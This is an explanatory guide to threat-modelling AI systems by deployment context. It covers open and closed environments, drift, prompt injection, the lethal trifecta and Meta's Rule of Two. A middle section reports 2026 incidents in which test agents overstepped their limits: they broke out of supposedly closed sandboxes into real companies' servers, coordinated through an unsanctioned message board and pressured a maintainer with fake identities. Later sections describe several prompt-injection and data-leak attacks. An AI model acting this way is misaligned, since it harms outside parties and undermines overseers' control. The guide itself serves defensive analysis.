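# Assessing an AI system's risk from its threat model and deployment context

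## What is a threat model, and what does the deployment add to it?

A threat model is a description, usually a few pages and a diagram, of what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what they assume those attackers know, want and can do. Software engineers have been writing threat models since about 1999, and they now write them for systems that contain machine learning, where part of the program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, "model" means a piece of software, such as a classifier (which sorts inputs into categories) or a language model (which produces text).

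The deployment context is the setting a system runs in: its users, its inputs, its connections, and the decisions its outputs inform. Most of a threat model consists of facts about that setting, so the same machine-learning model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

### How software security does it

Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, reduces the activity to four questions. A team asks "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", what it will do about those problems, and whether it did a good job. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that he arrived at the wording between 2006 and 2014 and chose it carefully. Asking what "we" are "working on" rather than "building" keeps a team from reopening every old decision in the product. "What can go wrong?" lets people answer without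 first arguing about what counts as a threat. The third question leaves room for answers other than a repair. For example, a company that photographs customers' identity cards at sign-up and never looks at them again might stop collecting them. The version in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which Shostack and fourteen other practitioners wrote, ends with "a good enough job". Shostack grants that this suits beginners, but finds "good enough" hard to judge over the long run.

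To answer the first question, a team usually lists its assets and draws a picture of the system. An asset is anything of value that needs protection. The examples in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* include credit card data, machine-learning models and their training data, and less tangible things such as customer trust. The picture is usually a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, and the flows of data between them. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, drew one for a small company's product that reads customers' e-mails and writes market reports for them. The diagram had 10 processes (three of them using a language model), 7 data stores, 2 external entities and 27 data flows,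 each of which is a place where something could go wrong.

Arrows that cross a trust boundary matter more than others. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one, and engineers often draw it as a dashed red line. The standard example is the edge between the public internet and a company's own network. In the e-mail product, an obvious place for the line is where a customer's PDF attachment arrives for processing. The system may need to check or block whatever crosses the line.

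To answer the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They check whether each kind applies to each element of the diagram. Microsoft recommends this method for novices but cautions that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker would catch. It also advises teams to examine their assumptions, such as that every logged-in user means well, and to work out what happens if one is false.

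A threat model also describes the attacker. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) argue in *SoK* that one can measure a system's security only against the goals and capabilities of the adversaries it is meant to withstand. Their example is a system that detects network intrusions. An insider may be able to read the detection model, while an eavesdropper sees only the network traffic. The insider is strictly stronger, so a defence that stops the eavesdropper may do nothing against the insider.

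### What machine learning changes

Threat modelling developed around software with known code paths and predictable inputs, as Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out. Machine learning systems don't fit those assumptions, partly because their behaviour also depends on the data they learn from. An engineer can read every line of a spam filter's code and find nothing wrong, but the filter can still let an attacker's mail through if the attacker added false examples to its training data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) attribute this family of attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST.

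An input can be an attack even when the software has no flaw in the usual sense. A classic attack on ordinary software needs a bug, such as a missing length check that lets an overlong input overwrite memory, and a programmer can fix the bug by adding the check. For a machine-learning model, there may be no check to add. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that for many of them, nobody can say exactly what a valid input is. For example, a self-driving car should ignore a stop sign projected onto the road, even though the projection can be a perfectly good image of a stop sign.

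Many classifiers also cannot decline to classify an input. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that an insurer uses to sort people into three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. If the model is given the records of someone whose only complaint is nearsightedness, it will still output one of the three.

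The mathematics of training explains part of this. Training looks for a function h that makes the expected error small:

r(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, ℓ measures how wrong the output h(x) is, and E is the average over inputs drawn from some distribution D. Developers assume that D is the same in training and in use. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can therefore have a very low average error and still be badly wrong on inputs that are rare under D. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. An attacker can choose inputs instead of drawing them from D, and one who has learned to find that 0.1% and sends nothing else will make the classifier wrong every time, even though its published accuracy of 99.9% is correct for ordinary inputs.

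A wrong output may also raise no error. A program that crashes usually leaves a record, but a misclassified image comes back in the normal format, at the normal speed, often with high confidence. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, mostly by crude means such as cropping, masking or blurring images. They found those 100 because the detector sends uncertain cases to human analysts. The samples would not have included any page that it had confidently classified as harmless.

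*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies five trust boundaries in a language-model service, one of which runs through the text that the model reads. The developer's instructions are on one side, the user's request is further out, and third-party material, such as web pages and documents, is furthest out. An engineer can draw this boundary on a diagram, but current models have no point at which to enforce it because all three arrive as one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that a language model reads, and the model then treats that text as instructions. The injection is indirect when someone other than the user planted the text.

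The four questions still apply to language models, but the range of things that can go wrong has changed. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps the questions and offers a new counterpart to STRIDE for the second, "What can go wrong?"

### Where the attacks enter

Papernot and colleagues describe a running system as a pipeline that collects input from sensors or files, converts it into digital form, computes an output with the model, and passes that output to a person or machine that acts on it. In a car, a camera image becomes pixels, the model labels them "stop sign", and the car brakes. Training happens earlier and has its own pipeline, in which someone collects data and an algorithm fits the model to it. Each of the main attacks occurs at a particular stage of these pipelines.

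In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of e-mails to Gmail to try to mistrain Google's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add a small patch to some training images and change their labels. The model then works normally until it is given an image with the patch. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attack usually requires control of both the training data and the input at run time.

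In an **evasion** attack, the attacker changes an input to a running system so that the model gets it wrong. Several US state agencies used the face-recognition service ID.me to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, in which people wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else.

**Model theft**, which the research literature usually calls model extraction, also requires only access to a running system. The attacker sends it many inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy on them. A spammer could copy a commercial spam filter this way, then test new messages against the copy without the filter's owner seeing. The copy doesn't have to be exact, because different models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so theft is often a step towards evasion.

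**Extraction of training data** uses the same access to recover records the model was trained on. For example, an attacker might prompt a chatbot until it outputs a private document from its training data. A weaker form, membership inference, reveals only whether a given person's record was in the data. That can be enough to do harm if the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

The harm usually happens when something acts on the model's output. Papernot's example is a network controller that relies on a model to detect intrusions. If an attacker can make the model give wrong answers, the whole network may stop working, including parts that don't use machine learning.

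### Microsoft's 2019 question list

An early attempt to turn all this into questions for working engineers came from Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. They wrote it for security design reviews at Microsoft, on the grounds that security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills and need a common script. It has three headings, which in plain words are:

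- Assume that an attacker may have compromised the training data, and the supplier of that data too.
- Identify what the model or product could do that would harm customers, online or in the physical world.
- Identify every source of dependencies, including data providers, along with any outside product that puts its own front end on the service.

Under the first heading, reviewers ask, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" They also ask how the team would notice wrong outputs that trigger no error report. Under the second, they ask what it would take to trick the service into locking out legitimate users. Under the third, they ask whether the product uses ready-made models from other companies, and how the team checks that its suppliers are trustworthy.

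Most of these questions concern the people who supply the model's data, the people who can query it, and what happens when it errs. Very few concern its internal design. The list is partly dated, since it describes data poisoning as the greatest security threat in machine learning and does not include prompt injection among its eleven threats. Microsoft's current guidance puts more emphasis on the connections between components, where failures often occur, and treats threat modelling as an ongoing practice instead of a one-time checklist.

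### Five questions that the model alone cannot answer

Evtimov and colleagues had full access to the systems they attacked, and the weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix them. The effort an attack required also varied with the setting. An attacker can replace the whole picture on a cloud service that accepts image files, but has to build a physical object or project a convincing fake to attack a camera. Zhou and colleagues make a related point about language models, which a customer might reach directly from the provider, run in an environment the customer controls, or buy access to through a reseller. Customers who go through a reseller may be unable to verify which model they are using.

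Five questions bring out facts of this kind:

1. Is the environment open or closed? In an open environment, people outside the operator's control can supply inputs, or inputs are not limited to a known range. In a closed one, the operator controls or vets every source of input and every connection to the outside.
2. Who controls what the system reads while it runs?
3. Who would attack, what would they want, and what could they do?
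4. What does the system depend on upstream? An upstream dependency is anything it is built from or relies on, such as training data, pre-trained models, software packages and outside services.
5. What depends on the system downstream? A downstream dependency is any person, program or decision that relies on its outputs.

If a museum uses an image classifier that is wrong 1% of the time to sort 200,000 scanned photographs from its own vaults, about 2,000 will end up in the wrong folder. An archivist can move them when she comes across them, and nobody gains anything from the errors. If a website uses the same classifier to block forbidden pictures uploaded by the public, some users will want it to fail, and they can try again. If each altered version of a picture had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who submitted 100 versions would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100)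 of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent. Near-copies tend to get the same verdict, which lowers the odds, while an attacker who learns from each refusal raises them. Still, the risk depends heavily on how many tries the website allows, which can't be determined by examining the model alone.

The museum still faces some risk, because a downloaded model file can carry malicious code that attacks the computer it runs on, whatever photographs it sorts. But a backdoor in the classifier would probably stay inactive, since no outsider can submit a photograph containing the trigger. If the museum then adds a web page where the public can donate photographs, and sends them to the same classifier, the backdoor's author can submit one with the trigger, even though nobody has changed the model.

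## Is the environment open or closed?

When the museum invited the public to donate photographs, it opened its classifier to strangers. A deployment can be open in other ways too, and a team that checks for one can easily miss another. "Open" can describe who may submit inputs, whether those inputs stay within a known range, and whether the system can reach the outside world or outsiders can reach it. The answers often differ for the same system:

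| System | Who may submit inputs | Range of inputs | Outside connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that checks bottles in a factory | Staff | One kind of bottle under fixed lights | None |
| Cheque reader in a bank's deposit machine | Any customer | Digits in a printed box | The bank's own network |
| Assistant that summarises documents for a law firm | Staff | Any text at all | None |
| Coding agent in a company's test environment | Staff | A fixed list of tasks | A store of software packages |
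| Self-driving taxi | Anyone on or near the road | Anything that can appear on a street | Mobile network |

The cheque reader takes input from anyone with an account, including fraudsters, but it only has to read ten digits. The law firm's assistant is the reverse: only employees can use it, but they may give it anything from a contract to a client's poetry. (Some of those documents will come from outsiders, which leaves room for prompt injection.)

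Each kind of openness creates a different risk. If strangers can submit inputs, some of them will want the system to fail. If the range of inputs is unbounded, the system will make mistakes on inputs unlike those in its training data, even when nobody is attacking it. An outside connection affects how far damage can spread, either into the system or out of it.

The terms "open-weight" and "open-box" describe the model and the attacker's knowledge of it, not the environment. A model is open-weight if its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. An attack is open-box (many papers say "white-box") if the attacker knows the model's internals. A hospital can run an open-weight model on a computer with no network connection, and a company can put a model with secret weights behind a public chat page. The terms are related because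 anyone who downloads an open-weight model can practice an open-box attack on it. To attack the hospital's copy, though, they still need a way to get their malicious input to the hospital's computer.

### Bounding the range of inputs

Makers of automated vehicles call a bounded range of conditions an operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering society SAE's 2018 standard J3016, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". The limits can concern weather, place, time of day, or features of the traffic and the road. The *operational design domain* entry in an online version of the ISO 14812 vocabulary gives the example of a system that drives only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

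ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing these domains, applies mainly to vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, which drive themselves only in some conditions. At level 5 the domain is unlimited, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, so a level 5 car's environment would by definition be open in this sense.

According to guidance from the University of York, developers who have written down the limits should also show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. If they can't show that it is safe enough, they may have to restrict the conditions further. Restricting the conditions is also useful for other kinds of AI system when the evidence covers only part of the intended range.

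Regulators have started to ask for this sort of evidence. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers operational design domains and monitoring after deployment.

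The second of York's three demands is usually the hardest. A car can check some conditions with ordinary instruments, such as a clock, a satellite receiver or a rain sensor. But every listed condition can hold while the camera records something absent from the training data, such as a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights. Researchers call the task of spotting such inputs out-of-distribution detection.

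The model's own confidence is a poor guide here. A classifier typically computes a score z for each category and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left for "none of these", and they depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the bottle camera sorts bottles into "sound", "cracked" and "underfilled", and someone drops a glove on the conveyor belt. If the glove produces scores of 9, 2 and 1, the camera will report a sound bottle with 99.9% confidence.

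A separate detector can compare each input with the training examples and flag the ones that lie far from all of them. But unfamiliar inputs are rare, so most of its alarms can be false. For example, a detector in a car that processes ten images a second might catch 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, out of a million images the detector will correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950. Fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real, and the car will get a false one about every two seconds. Real systems can do better by combining successive images, but a car still can't pull over at every alarm.

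A factory can often avoid the problem by physically limiting what reaches the system, for example with a chute that only fits bottles. Nobody can do that with a public road or a chat window that accepts any text.

### Drift without an attacker

Closing the environment makes attacks less likely, because an attacker needs an insider, a supplier or an overlooked connection. But the data can still change after training, even if nobody means harm, which engineers call drift. The inputs may change, as when the museum buys a new scanner, or the right answers may change, as when the curators decide that pictures of trams belong under "transport" instead of "street scenes".

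Suppose the museum's classifier is wrong on 1% of paper prints and 12% of glass negatives, and has so far sorted only prints. The archivists then reach a part of the vault where 30% of the items are negatives. Without any outside interference, the error rate rises to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 12% = 4.3%. On 200,000 items, that is 8,600 mistakes instead of the 2,000 the museum expected.

Drift is easier to catch than an attack because it changes the overall error rate. An archivist who checks 300 random items by hand would expect to find about 3 errors before the change and about 13 after it. The same check would be nearly useless against an attacker. If someone slipped 5 altered pictures into the 200,000, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Sampling is therefore still necessary in a closed setting, but it isn't enough in an open one.

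### Testing a claim that a setting is closed

People often call a system closed because it isn't on the internet. To test the claim, a team can make four lists:

1. **Sources:** everything that supplies data while the system runs, including sensors and whatever passes in front of them.
2. **Connections:** every network link in or out, including minor ones for logs, clocks and licence checks.
3. **Shared services:** anything the system uses alongside other systems, such as storage, package stores and login credentials.
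4. **Maintenance routes:** update channels, suppliers' remote logins, technicians' laptops and memory sticks.

For each item, the team asks who controls what is at the other end. If it is another system, the team makes the same four lists for that system, and continues until every path ends at either something the operator fully controls or the outside world. If any path reaches the outside world, the claim that the environment is closed is false.

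The bottle camera in the table looks closed in all three senses, but two of its three connections lead outside the plant in two steps. It sends its counts to a server in the plant, which e-mails a weekly report to head office, and it gets its updates from a laptop that the technician takes home. The third connection is to a clock on the same network as the server. The indirect connections may be an acceptable risk for a bottle camera, but the factory should know about them before it decides to skip other protections.

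The lists record what people believe about a system, and those beliefs can be wrong. Someone also has to try to reach the outside from inside the environment, and try again whenever the setup changes. In its technical report on the incident described below, OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, none of which seemed relevant to security.

### Test environments that were open after all

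In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had attacked real companies and people from inside cybersecurity tests. In most of these tests, the agents were supposed to have no internet access.

The largest case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. But so that agents could install software, the sandboxes could reach an internal OpenAI package service that did have internet access. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their tasks. OpenAI later found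 that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

A list of shared services would have shown this path. The list wouldn't have revealed the flaws, which nobody at OpenAI knew about, but anyone who traced the whole path would have seen that the isolation depended on one piece of another company's software having no serious bugs.

The package service also connected the sandboxes to each other. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credentials for it, and agents began to leave notes there for other agents, which nobody had planned. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the week of July 7 to 13. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used this unsanctioned channel that week. Each of those sandboxes would have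 appeared closed on a diagram of the system.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the agents' activity. The first note appeared on May 12. In late May, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day.

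The people leading that response repaired the service and revoked the agents' credentials. But they did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, even though colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI agrees that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The July responders treated the incident as a compromised server. If they had been testing the claim that the sandboxes were closed, the same evidence would have shown that it was false.

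OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, over six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open, so they didn't have to break out of the test environments. It had been left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the environments. In one run, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic says that carefully checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

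In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. So even after it knew what to look for, Anthropic didn't at first have a complete list of its open test environments.

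Meta told reporters that a misconfiguration by Irregular, which was also Anthropic's supplier, had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to CTV News. A spokesperson for Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, Shepparton News reported. In early August, OpenAI disclosed two further incidents of its own, including one in which a model broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

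The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

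The behaviour varied a lot between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. These rates can't be carried over to other settings, because the numbers are small and come from one unusual task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could only succeed by going beyond the intended limits.

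AISI's sandboxes worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them or attack the institute's own systems. But agents could still reach other people's systems over the internet, so a claim that an environment is closed should specify whom it protects. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

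### The agent inside the boundary

Threat models usually assume that the attacker is outside the environment and the assets are inside it. Anthropic concedes that a test environment full of made-up companies can look low-risk because it contains nothing worth stealing, and says that the way it models these threats has to change. In these incidents, the agent under test endangered other people's systems. A threat model for a capable agent should therefore list outsiders' systems among the assets and the agent itself among the possible attackers.

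The team can describe the agent as an attacker without a theory of its motives, by asking what it can do, what its task rewards, and what help it can find. The task mattered a great deal in the OpenAI incident. Beforehand, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. OpenAI found that these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a lot of time, an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up is more dangerous in a sandbox than the same agent with a task it can finish.

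The deployment changes the risk here too. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product. The July tests lacked those protections. A team that had studied only the public product would have badly underestimated the danger of the same model in the laboratory.

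The evidence so far suggests that even a well-trained agent belongs in the threat model. In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they mistook their environment for a simulation, which would make faulty setup the main problem. Its later assessment withdrew part of that explanation. When researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour didn't change much, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so less often, but still about 30% of the time.

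Some researchers think that focusing on the agent's behaviour misplaces the blame. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She thinks talk of agents "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, answers that agents from several developers repeatedly used methods nobody had authorised, even though the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this.

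Both seem partly right. People left the connections open, chose the impossible tasks and didn't run the monitors. But AISI had accepted the same open connection with weaker models and had not anticipated how far the newer agents would go. Treating the agent as a possible attacker means that the people who build an environment also have to check what the agent might do before they call it closed, and they are still responsible for how they set it up.

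Whether the environment is open or closed may soon have legal consequences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies over these breaches. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Such an exemption is easiest to defend when the research can't affect anyone outside the laboratory.

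The message board also invalidated the assumption that OpenAI controlled what its agents read. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it reasoned that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

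## Who controls what the system reads while it runs?

OpenAI expected its agents to read their tasks, their files and the output of their tools, and nobody had counted the package service as a source of instructions. A team can look for such sources in advance by listing every channel through which a system takes in data while it runs, and asking who can write to each one. Writing to a channel means doing anything that changes what arrives through it, so a person who holds a printed photograph up to a camera is writing to that camera. (Training data reaches the model earlier, by routes that depend on the system's suppliers.)

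| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | The user, and the author of any text the user pastes in |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can save a file to the store, or get an employee to save one |
| Web pages | The site's owner, its advertisers, and anyone who can post a comment or a listing |
| E-mail | Anyone who knows the address |
| Tool results | The tool's provider, and whoever supplied the data it returns |
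| Stored memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text it has summarised |
| Sensors | Anyone who can change what is in front of them |
| Messages from other agents | Those agents, and anyone who can write to what they read |

People who don't own a channel can often write to it. For example, if a company's public contact form feeds its customer database, strangers can write to that database. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and dynamically loaded script as a possible source of malicious instructions for an agent that uses a browser. An advertiser may therefore be able to add to what an agent reads on a newspaper's site, even if the newspaper is trustworthy.

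Memory is easy to overlook because the agent writes it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes three Google researchers' warning that if an agent summarises a malicious document and stores the result as a "fact", that entry can influence the agent's behaviour in later, unrelated conversations. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that the agent may keep acting on a false premise long after the original document is gone.

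The same list works for a classifier, but an attacker can do less with a classifier. Someone who alters a cheque can only make the bank's cheque reader output the wrong digits, and the worst outcome depends on what the bank's software does with them. An agent built on a language model can output any command its tools accept, so a strange cheque might lead it to e-mail the bank's customer list if it has access to the list and a tool for sending mail.

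### Tracing a path from a stranger to an action

Once the team has its list of channels, it can work backwards from the actions it would regret:

1. List every action that could do harm, including minor ones such as loading an image.
2. For each action, find the model output that triggers it.
3. List everything the model has read by the time it produces that output.
4. For each item, find out who wrote it. If it came from a store, find out who can write to the store, and continue until every path ends at a person or an organisation.
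5. Mark any check along the path that would still work if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted.

Suppose the museum from the earlier examples gives its archivist an assistant that can read the catalogue, look up donors' records and send email. A stranger submits a photograph through the donation page and types an instruction in the description box to include other donors' home addresses in any reply. The form saves this text in the catalogue. A week later, the archivist asks the assistant to thank the month's donors. The assistant reads the catalogue entries, including the stranger's text, and may then send the stranger the addresses.

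The stranger's text crossed the trust boundary a week earlier, when the stranger submitted the form, and saving it in an internal database did not make it more trustworthy. Security engineers call such data tainted. The fourth step is meant to find it, even when the assistant appears on a diagram to read only from the museum's own catalogue.

The number of paths grows quickly because one model reads everything and can call every tool. If the assistant reads five channels that outsiders can write to and can take four harmful actions, there are 5 × 4 = 20 paths to check. The museum could split the work between two assistants that never exchange text. If one reads four of the channels and can take one of the actions, and the other reads the fifth channel and can take the other three actions, only 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7 paths remain.

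Some actions that look harmless can leak data. When a chat window displays an image, it asks a server for the file at a particular web address, and an address can contain any text. If an attacker gets the model to produce an image link to his own server with a password at the end of the address, the server receives the password as soon as the window tries to show the image. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that any tool that can make a web request can leak data this way, as can a link the user clicks.

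One of his examples is a tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The tool could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file. It could also publish proposed changes where outsiders would see them. A stranger's bug report could therefore lead an agent to publish private code using only this tool.

Willison also describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that looked like a guide for programmers. The agent that read the page collected passwords and code from the user's files, then used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

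### Why the model can't just ignore the stranger

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in a customer's name, an attacker can enter a name that contains a command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database doesn't run anything in the name as a command.

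Language models have no equivalent, because everything they read arrives as one sequence of tokens. The Google paper acknowledges this and adds that agents that plan in a loop are at higher risk, because each step is another point where malicious data could take control.

Many developers train their models to rank instructions by where they came from. This lowers the odds that a model will follow a stranger's instructions but doesn't eliminate the risk. A blanket rule against following instructions in outside text wouldn't work, because users often want an agent to follow them, for example to install a program using the steps on its website. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write text that makes a harmful step look necessary.

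Early demonstrations of prompt injection mostly involved a user typing something that overrode the developer's instructions. A user who talks a chatbot into breaking its rules, which Willison prefers to call jailbreaking, mainly causes trouble for the company that runs it. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content the system reads, such as a web page, and uses the agent against its own user.

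By June 2025, Willison could list successful attacks of this kind on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Slack, xAI and others. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by closing the route through which data got out. Attackers could still fool the models, but they no longer received any data by doing so.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the best-known cases. Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's mail and documents. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, an attacker could use the flaw to extract data without any interaction from the user. Avoiding suspicious links would not have helped, because Copilot did the reading. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise warns that an attack may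 need no input from the user, and that a company can't solve injection once and then forget about it.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison advises assuming that injections will sometimes work and looking at what the agent could do next. He warns against combining three features, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions in and the outside connection carries the private data out.

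A user can apply this test without knowing anything about the model. Users can also easily fail it by accident, because people now add tools to their agents one at a time. Someone might connect an agent to a private calendar and later to web search, and neither tool's maker would know about the other. A mail account can supply all three features by itself, since it contains private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send replies.

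However, the trifecta only covers data theft. An attacker who gets an agent to delete files or transfer money may not need to see private data or receive a message.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third feature to cover this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent acting on its own should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

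- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta named the rule after one for programmers who work on Chromium, the software that Google's Chrome browser is built on.

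Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam message with instructions for the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to him. The attack works because the bot reads mail from strangers (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send messages (C). Removing any one of these stops the attack.

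**Without A**, the bot can search the inbox and send replies, but it reads mail only from trusted senders such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. The owner loses help with messages from strangers, which make up most of the inbox for many people. The protection also depends on what "trusted" means, since a friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of her account.

**Without B**, the bot can read anything and send mail, but it has no access to sensitive data. Meta's example is a test environment. The model may follow instructions in the spam, but the bot has no private messages to forward. This setup suits developers testing the bot, but a mail assistant is of little use to an owner whose mail it can't read.

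**Without C**, the bot reads everything, but it can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An attacker may get the bot to write the message he wants, but the message isn't sent. This is probably the most practical choice for an ordinary user, as long as someone has also blocked the less obvious ways for data to get out, such as images that load automatically.

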